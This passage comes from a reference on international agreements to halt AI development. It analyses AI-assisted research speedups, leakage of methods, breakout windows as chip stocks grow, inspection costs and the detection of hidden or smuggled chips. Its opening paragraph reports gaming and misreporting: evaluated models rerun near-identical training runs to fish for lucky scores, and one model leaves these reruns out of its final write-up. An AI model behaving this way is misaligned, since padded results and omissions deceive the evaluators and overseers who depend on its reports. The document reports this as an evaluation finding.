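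Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain once Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its repeated runs in its final write-up.

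Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both inventing a complicated research idea and carrying one out, which would matter to a violator that had stolen a method and expected AI to implement it.

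| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI had to do | Improve a score on eight given problems | Invent a training method |
| Compute per attempt | Up to 40 H100-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Human standard | Best attempt by recruited experts | One recent research paper |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 15 percent of the paper's gain, among models that had not seen it |

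The results are compatible because the tests require different things. In *TasteVal*, the model gets a clear problem and a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The efficiency of Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method was never hidden from the experts. But real research often has no reliable score either.

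They also searched 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs for a component that did not exist in the literature, and found none. Most of the stronger submissions combined known components. The human experts did not invent anything new in their 40 hours either, so this result does not show that people are better at inventing components. Epoch's test is more demanding because its human standard is a successful published invention rather than what an expert could achieve in a fixed time.

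Both studies found that models handle random variation badly. In the best human attempts in *TasteVal*, people first measured how much the score changed between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A secret project that relied on such models would need skilled people to verify the models' results, or it might waste a large training run on a method that does not work.

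Which study is more relevant depends on what work the violator still has to do. A violator that starts just below a dangerous capability may only have to tune known methods and apply them on more chips, and *TasteVal* suggests that AI can already speed this up. After a strict compute ban, a violator might need new methods, and Epoch's test suggests AI would help less with those. Research by AI is therefore a greater risk under a capability-triggered halt, both because the violator has a stronger model and because its remaining work may suit that model better.

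Suppose an overt breakout takes six months of experiments, one month for the main run and three months of later training. If AI makes the experiments 2.3 times as efficient and changes nothing else, the breakout takes 6.6 months instead of ten. A tenfold gain would bring it down to 4.6 months. The breakout could take less than four months only if AI also shortened the training itself, for example by finding methods that need less compute.

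If the gain kept doubling every three months, Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold gain would pass tenfold and reach about 37-fold within a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend on short single-chip tasks also holds in large companies. Their own data give a reason for doubt, because the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

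People also dispute whether the use of AI in research explains the recent acceleration of AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI coding agents, but nobody explained the first that way, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

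If so, the acceleration is weak evidence of how fast AI can speed up its own development, and forecasts that extend it would make breakout times look too short. But the explanation does not account for the gains measured in *TasteVal*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also still see fast improvement in late 2026, and they add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Current models fall well short of replacing a research team, but governments could not count on AI remaining weak at research for the length of an agreement.

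### How much leaks to a violator

A violator can use some methods that others have found. Under Plan A, lawful developers continue to make progress, and some of it reaches hidden projects. A co-author of the plan estimates how much would reach them under each of three secrecy policies.

| Policy | Progress in methods and data that leaks | Progress through training compute that leaks | Share of all progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
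|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their methods | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish filtered reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Methods stay secret | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The overall share is based on the assumption that half of the progress comes from better methods and data and half from more training compute. The gains from compute are stored in the model weights, so they leak only if someone steals the weights.

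The gap between 38 and 7 percent is larger than it looks, because improvements multiply. Suppose lawful developers improve their models as much as a 10,000-fold increase in compute would, and a hidden project gets the stated share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The project's gain would be equivalent to having 33 times as much compute with open publication, nine times as much with filtered reports, and about twice as much with full secrecy. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then do the work of 330,000, 90,000 or about 20,000 chips using the old methods.

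Plan A nevertheless prefers open publication, which it calls total research transparency. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works at METR, anyone could then see the training code and designs that an AI researcher can see, and could run the same experiments. Even the researchers could not see the weights, and customer data would stay private.

Outside scientists could then look for dangers no government had thought to ask about, and rival companies could spot violations of vague rules. METR now has to justify each question it asks AI companies, and the companies can remove sensitive information from its reports. The newsletter's author acknowledges that full openness would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China.

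It would also shorten breakouts in a way the leakage percentages do not fully reflect. A state could lawfully learn the methods and run many of the experiments, so the two stages that probably take longest could be over before the violation began. Other states would see only ordinary research until the forbidden training started. Plan A accepts this risk on the condition that permitted methods improve slowly and hidden clusters stay small.

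The estimates are one person's judgements, and real leakage could differ a lot. A single defector who knew the best training procedure could give a hidden project most of that procedure's value at once. But Fable 5.1 failed to implement a method it had probably read about, which suggests that published code is not always enough without the experience needed to make it work.

### What anyone can already download

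Even a state with no AI industry can start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Raschka calculated a three-month lag for the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the lag of Chinese open-weight models at about four months.

If governments halted development today, any violator could therefore begin with a model only three or four months behind the best public ones on such tests. The real gap may be larger, because test scores can overstate the ability of a model whose developer has optimised for them, and leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

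The main obstacle for a small group is the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to four bits each, they fill 1,500 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in sixteen H100s. A group that stayed within MIRI's limit on undeclared clusters would have to keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which would make it run slowly.

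Further training takes more memory. Standard methods that adjust every parameter need around 16 bytes per parameter, or 48,000 gigabytes for this model. That is the memory of 600 H100s, although methods that adjust only a small part of the network need far fewer. At 2025 prices, 600 H100s cost about $19 million, which almost any government could afford.

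## How the available time changes as chips accumulate

If chips keep accumulating during a halt, as they would under Plan A, a violator needs less and less time to get ahead, even though the permitted models stay the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how fast that time shrinks during a pause between two rival countries and when it becomes too short for the pause to hold.

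### How a follower catches up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period in which AI takes over AI research. The period begins with an AI that can do the engineering work in machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.

Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. A country's progress per month is

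progress = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^½.

Here *x* is the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. The factor φ(*F*) measures how much the existing models help with research, and it rises tenfold between the two milestones. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. With compute doubling every six months, research at a given capability level gets twice as fast every year. A country that uses half its compute for this research needs 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

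One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower does its own research, but at the same date and capability level it advances at 13 percent of the leader's speed. It also picks up the leader's discoveries, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. This diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, and it must cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

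*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

In the full model, the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Both numbers are inputs. Gan chose the speeds of research and diffusion to match estimates by Lifland and colleagues, who put the American lead over China at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year if the United States halted. The model therefore adds no evidence that a real follower would need a year, but it does show how the catch-up time changes as compute grows.

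### The shrinking window

If both countries pause but keep installing chips, the gap between their models stays the same. If the follower then begins a secret programme, it starts from the same point as before but has more compute for its own research.

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
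| 24 | 5.74 months |

Over two years, compute grows sixteenfold and the follower's own research becomes four times as fast, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because extra chips do not speed up diffusion. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, its catch-up time after two years would be 28 percent of the original, compared with 48 percent in the table.

Gan takes the catch-up time, subtracts the months the leader would need to restart its own development, and calls the remainder the response window. The leader has to discover the violation within that window. This is the same test as in the time budget at the beginning, except that the response delay is subtracted first. A leader that needs two months to restart has ten months to discover a violation at the start of the pause, but less than four months two years into it.

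An inspection system that is good enough when governments sign can therefore become inadequate later, even if it works just as well. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme, they would discover one that began on the first day two months before the follower could overtake the leader. If the programme began a year later, they would discover it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

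The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to overtake a paused leader, not how long it needs to build a dangerous AI model. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader if the leader stays paused for 36 months. But the leader then restarts with far more productive research and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if the follower can use its better models before the leader recovers. For an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, the catch-up time is therefore only a rough guide to the breakout time.

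### The price of deterrence

Inspections cost money, and a shorter window requires more of them. To find out when they become too expensive, Gan assigns a value to each possible outcome of the pause. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

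| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of a payoff of 3, made up of 1 for survival and 2 for half the control. Subtracting the cost of 0.2 gives an expected payoff of 2.5.

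A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time. If its rival does notice and restarts, the two countries race and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth no more than the 2.5 from pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. If inspectors discover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, they need

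*m* = 0.383 / *w*.

At the start of the pause, when the window *w* is 12 months, a discovery rate of 0.032 per month is enough, so a violation would go unnoticed for 31 months on average. The required rate doubles each time the window halves.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the inspections. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, and inspections reduce it by 27 times the monthly discovery rate *m*, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, a length Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this length in month 18.9, and from then on the inspections needed to deter cheating reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

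| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Development from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

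If inspections cost half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months remains for the follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. Joint safety research helps by making a pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by breaking it and are willing to pay for more inspections.

These dates are illustrative, because no evidence guides the values that Gan assigns to survival, control and the cost of inspections. In the model, doubling the cost of inspections would prevent the pause from beginning. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that both countries accept every finding at once, but disputes over the evidence would use up part of the window. On the other hand, Gan considers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more reason to keep it.

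Deterrence in this sense is also much weaker than prevention. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To hold that figure to 10 percent with a 12-month window, governments would need six times as many inspections. The burden on each country would then be 5.2 on the same scale, more than three times its gain from the pause. Governments that fear extinction might accept that burden because they would value the pause far more, but the countries in the example would not.

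### Whether a rival would really restart

The only penalty for cheating in the model is that the other country resumes development. This deters a cheater only if the other country would do so. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Compared with waiting, racing recovers half the control over the future, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but adds 0.6 in costs and loses 0.2 through the added danger to the country's survival.

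The answer changes if racing is more dangerous. Gan also runs the game with risks from the scenario the model is based on, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower get ahead than race. The follower can predict this, so no number of inspections would deter it. The pause becomes enforceable only after 6.1 months, when both countries have done enough safety research to make a race survivable, and it stops being enforceable in month 10.4.

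If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the leader would restart from the first day. But pausing would then gain the countries so little that they would hardly pay for inspections. The pause could hold for a few days at the normal price of inspections, and for 5.3 months at half that price.

Any agreement that relies on the threat of a new race faces a serious difficulty. The governments most willing to sign would be those most afraid of AI, and they would also be the least willing to restart AI development. Restarting also would not prevent a dangerous model, since a second country would then be working on one. An agreement meant to prevent such models would need a penalty that stops the violator, such as disabling its chips.

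### Rivals of equal strength

A lead gives a country time because the follower must first close the gap, and a follower with more compute closes it faster. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as many inspections. At Gan's original price, those inspections would cost more than the countries would pay. At half that price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months the follower needs, so the pause could at least begin.

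The outcome also depends on who would win a race. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from pausing and be more tempted to cheat, and the pause would end in month 10.8.

Between countries with equally good models, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, so catch-up time is no longer a useful measure. Gan asks instead how large a lead would be decisive. A decisive lead of Δ months means as much progress as a country makes in the first Δ months of full-speed development. If the pause has lasted *d* months, a violator needs

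*w* = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γ*d*)]

months to gain that lead. Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, which is ln(2)/12 when the speed doubles every year. For a lead of 12 months, the formula reduces to *w* = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)).

| Lead that is decisive | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
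| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

The main example generously assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a leader that cheats, no matter how many chips the leader has added. The same formula can account for growth in the leader's compute. With that growth, and if a 12-month lead is decisive, the pause can hold only until month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

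The last row of the table comes closest to how an AI agreement would define breakout time. A violator with an 18-month lead has covered the whole scale and has an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If that counts as a dangerous model, the breakout time falls from 18 months to six and a half months over two years, even though the permitted models have not improved.

### Growing and frozen stocks compared

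Gan does not calculate what would happen if the agreement also froze the stock of chips, but the formula makes this easy. Unless credited to a source, the figures in the rest of this section are this reference's calculations using Gan's equations. They assume equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months.

| What happens to compute | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
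| It keeps growing during the pause | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| It is frozen, and growth resumes at breakout | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| It is frozen, and growth does not resume | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Governments also cut research compute to a quarter | 35 months | 35 months | 35 months |

The window is longer without growth because the violator has to do the same work with only the chips it started with. If compute had kept growing, its research would have averaged 1.44 times its first-day speed over 12 months. With constant compute, the same work takes 12 × 1.44 months, or about 17. With a quarter of that compute, research is half as fast and takes twice as long.

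After two years, a compute ban that froze the chip stock would leave three to four times as much breakout time as a capability-triggered halt that let the stock grow, even if both had stopped development at the same level. The difference comes entirely from the freeze, so a capability-triggered halt that also froze the stock would have the same advantage.

Whether a violator faces 12 months or 17 depends on how quickly it could start adding chips again. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Very large data centres also take years to build. The article gives two years for a site in Abilene and four to five for Meta's Hyperion cluster. A country that had completely stopped building would get few new chips in its first year, which makes 17 months the better estimate. If it had kept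 its factories running to make other kinds of chips, 12 months might be closer.

The violator can also move its existing chips to research. The calculation assumes that half of them do research while most of the others serve customers. In an overt breakout, a government could use them all for research, which would speed it up by a factor of 1.4 and bring the 17 months back down to 12. To get the 35 months in the last row, governments would therefore have to remove the chips or disable them so thoroughly that a violator could not quickly restore them. Ordering companies to use fewer chips for research would not be enough, because a violator would ignore the order.

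### How fast the stock would really grow

In the model, compute grows fourfold a year. This is about right for a leading company: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate in 2024 and 2025. The world's total stock grew more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025. More recent Epoch AI data show the capacity added each quarter doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew at that rate, the window would be 8.2 months after one year and 5.4 after two, instead of 7.0 and 3.9.

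The effect of compute on research speed is also uncertain. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times as much compute makes research 3.2 times as fast, while Plan A estimates five times. If compute again grows fourfold a year, the window under Plan A's estimate would be 6.0 months after one year and 2.6 months after two.

During an agreement, governments could choose the growth rate. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong commentary, the plan would cap growth in compute production at fourfold a year, which seems similar to the rate in the model. But the plan's supplement, quoted by Forethought, forecasts that the total stock of compute will grow much more slowly from 2034, by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. The plan's long pause at the level of top human experts falls in those years.

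The difference is large over a five-year pause. At fourfold growth a year, the window would shrink to 16 days, although experiments that take a fixed time would probably lengthen that somewhat. The window would shrink to 2.4 months if the stock doubled every year, and to 6.9 months if it grew by a quarter every year. Plan A's pause would therefore be considerably more stable than the main example suggests, but the enormous stock of chips built up before 2034 could make its starting window much shorter than 12 months.

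Stopping AI development might itself slow the growth in the number of chips. Gan treats the growth rate as given, but companies that could no longer train better models might order fewer chips. Or they might order just as many, if customers wanted to use existing models more.

### What a later trigger costs

In the model, full-speed development reaches the halfway point of the capability scale after about 15 months, and the second half takes about three more, because by then models help much more with research and the country has nearly six times as much compute as at the start. Gan places three-quarters of the danger of full-speed development in those last three months.

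A government might want to delay a halt until shortly before AI reaches dangerous capabilities. The table compares halting at the bottom of the scale with halting halfway up, for a violator that has to reach the top. Compute keeps growing in both cases.

| Where development stops | Breakout time at the start of the halt | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of the scale | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months |
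| Halfway up | 2.9 months | 1.5 months | 24 days |

The comparison slightly favors the earlier halt, because the later one begins 15 months afterward and chips accumulate under the earlier halt in the meantime. On the day the later halt begins, the breakout time under the earlier one is 9.8 months, still more than three times the 2.9 months under the later one. If governments had also frozen the stock of chips when the earlier halt began, its breakout time would be at least 18 months.

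Governments could make up for a late halt by cutting chips, but this would be very expensive. To get 12 months of breakout time from the halfway point, they would have to remove about 93 percent of the compute used for research and prevent the violator from adding any after breaking out. The chips would be worth much more at that stage than before because they would be running better models.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of the scale. The pattern is less sensitive to the overall speed of development. If the whole path took 36 months instead of 18, the second half would still take only about four months. Nobody has a test for when development is halfway along the path. A trigger meant for the halfway point might go off well before it, or when only a fifth of the path remained. An early trigger is safer partly because it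 leaves governments more room for error in placing it.

### Hidden chips and hidden methods

In Gan's model, a secret programme uses as much compute as the country's research did before the pause. But if inspectors were in the declared data centres, a covert violator would probably have only its hidden chips to use.

Plan A predicts that inspectors will miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. A country that put that share of its compute into secret research would need 33 months to gain a 12-month lead over an equally advanced rival. Two years into the pause, the time would have fallen to about 15 months if the hidden stock had grown as fast as the declared one. If the hidden stock had stayed the same size, the project would take more than eight years. A freeze on chip production therefore lengthens covert breakouts even more than overt ones, provided it also stops chips from leaking out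 of the factories.

The hidden share might be much larger. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and that some may keep them at military sites closed to inspectors. Barnett also points out that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters. Inspectors may know where 98 percent of the world's chips are and still have lost track of enough for a large training run. If 10 percent of a country's compute were hidden and the stock no longer grew, the breakout would take a little over three years instead of eight.

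Hidden methods are a more fundamental problem because the model omits them. In the model, research speed depends only on the capability of existing AI systems and the amount of compute. If both stay constant, so does the available time, and a freeze on chips preserves it indefinitely. In reality, people would keep thinking about how to train better AI systems, and a government could quietly collect their ideas without running any forbidden experiments until it was ready.

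A shortage of chips might not hold back algorithmic research much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Requirements for the compute-intensive improvements doubled each year, so a cap would stop more of the newer ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that language models would keep improving under even the strictest hardware controls.

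Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a violator had secretly collected improvements worth a factor of 3 a year, and these helped its research as much as an equal increase in compute would. After two years, its chips would do the work of nine times as many, and its research would be three times as fast. The table shows how much of the window would be left, again for equal rivals and a 12-month lead.

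| Secret improvement in methods | Window after two years, compute growing | Window after two years, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 months | 17 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold a year | 1.4 months | 6 months |

With a frozen stock, the available time is still about four times as long in every row, but it is no longer constant. Barnett considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse once it has happened, while the spread of chips is only difficult to reverse.

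## How soon a violation would be noticed

Other states can check a compute ban by looking for hidden AI chips. The chips draw power, give off heat and come from a handful of factories, so a hidden stock leaves traces from the day a state begins to gather it. A halt triggered by dangerous capabilities depends on what a model can do, which shows only when somebody tests it, so a violation may become noticeable later.

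### The first offence under each regime

Under a ban that limits compute, the first violation is something physical, such as an oversized training run or, in MIRI's draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can find such a cluster before a dangerous model exists, and sometimes before any training has begun.

A government may also refuse to admit inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that an agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself. Other states could also presume that the government is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. In either case, the refusal would end the detection delay.

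Under a capability-triggered halt, the first violation comes later than under a compute ban, when a state carries on after a test result that should have stopped it. If a model crosses the threshold in March and nobody tests it until August, no one has broken the agreement, but five months of breakout time have been lost. Those months have to count as part of the detection delay for the comparison to be fair.

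If evaluators test every six months, a model that crosses the threshold at a random moment goes untested for three months on average and six at most. If the test takes another month and the governments argue about the result for two, the delay averages six months and can reach nine. In Gan's model, a violator halfway up the capability scale needs only 2.9 months to reach the top. If the trigger were set at that halfway point, development could often reach the top of the scale before the halt began.

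### Chips that slipped past export controls

Smuggling provides the best evidence on how well outsiders track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many got through anyway. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power.

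Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. For the first, it listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most and has the least evidence to support it. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10 percent to well over half plausible. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

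The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where journalists have counted dozens of sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers by what each might sell in a year and adds an allowance for deals that bypass them, which gives about 700,000. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and blended the results. The two medians are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use some of the same cases.

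Two suspected schemes account for almost 90% of the chip diversion that Epoch AI lists. One involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Inspectors under a compute ban would also compare deliveries with the chips on site, which can reveal a large shortfall, but only after the chips are gone.

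The other scheme involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. US officials put a hold on shipments to one of its customers long before an indictment made the allegations public. Under an agreement, a gap like this would lengthen the detection delay, because the delay does not end when one agency privately suspects a violation.

The smuggling figure is an estimate of how many chips get past a control that the receiving country does not help to enforce. It does not measure how many chips China could hide under an agreement, because selling the chips is legal in China, and many may be in ordinary data centres that the government could declare if it signed.

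Plan A gives a much smaller estimate of the hidden stock. Its median estimate is that a competently run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, or 110,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The plan's figure for chips that inspectors would miss is 1.5 percent, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a share of one country's own chips, not of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a separate estimate, worked back from what China needs to train and run its models, came out nearly the same. Inspectors would then miss about 42,000 H100-equivalents in China.

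At 40 percent utilisation, 110,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days, and 42,000 would need ten weeks. If a dangerous model needed no more compute than that, other states would have to find the chips while the violator was still gathering them or building the site, because noticing the main training run would be too late.

### Finding the building

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips they monitor, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can still manage the first two under a low compute limit, because they know where the chips and factories are and can shut them down as a last resort. The search for hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like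 ordinary buildings and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to check.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 doesn't look distinctive. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

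The lower the limit, the smaller the sites inspectors have to find. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10^27 in two other proposals, with 10^25 in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The second column below gives the number of H100s needed to reach each amount of compute within a year at 40 percent utilisation.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | What a satellite could see |
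|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | Nothing distinctive |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | Cooling like that of many commercial buildings |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | A site near the lower limit of reliable detection |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | A large data centre that is difficult to conceal |

Inspectors would most need to catch clusters large enough to train a dangerous model, and could be late to notice some smaller breaches of a low limit. Better training methods reduce the size of cluster needed. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, a one-year project needs 8,000 chips now, 1,300 after a year and 220 after two, by which point satellites would not help inspectors find the cluster.

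These estimates assume that nobody tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, other states could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They get a loose upper bound from ownership records. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips.

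Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Developers can spread a training run over many small sites, though this makes training less efficient. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines whether monitoring the American power grid would reveal such sites. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty households. Utilities have already found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility used to give police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as a 16-chip cluster by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the electricity it sent down each line with what the meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

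Parshall finds that a cluster with its own electricity meter would nearly always stand out, because few businesses use that much power day and night, but one behind a larger customer's meter would not. Inspectors would therefore have to visit possible sites in person. In many scenarios, they would need about 30,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in the network, which is about as many inspections as the American workplace-safety agency already carries out.

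The study aims to find the network within two years, because longer runs are not worth starting. A developer who waits can use better chips and methods, so a later run eventually overtakes an earlier one. The longest run worth starting lasts

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for the money, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. Under a strict ban, Parshall takes these to be 6, 50 and 3 percent. Converted to continuous rates they add up to 0.49, which gives about two years.

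An agreement needs a target shorter than 24 months, because by then the model is finished and other states have no time left to respond. If they need six months to respond, inspectors would have to find the network by month 18, which takes about a third more inspections each year.

The method also depends on access to the utilities' data. Parshall focuses on private groups and does not consider sites that generate their own electricity. A government running a secret project itself would also control the utilities, so grid monitoring would help a government police its own companies more than it would reassure a rival.

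### A bigger haystack

The more chips are in lawful use, the harder it is to rule out a given number of hidden ones. Suppose 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be enough to build a dangerous model. With 22 million in the world, as at the end of 2025, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of them. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and inspectors would then have to account for more than 99.95 percent.

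According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The other 1 percent would be 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first case and two million in the second. A growing stock also means more shipments, more construction and more sites with heavy power use, any of which could conceal a diversion. Meanwhile, Gan's model shows that the time in which a discovery is still useful gets shorter.

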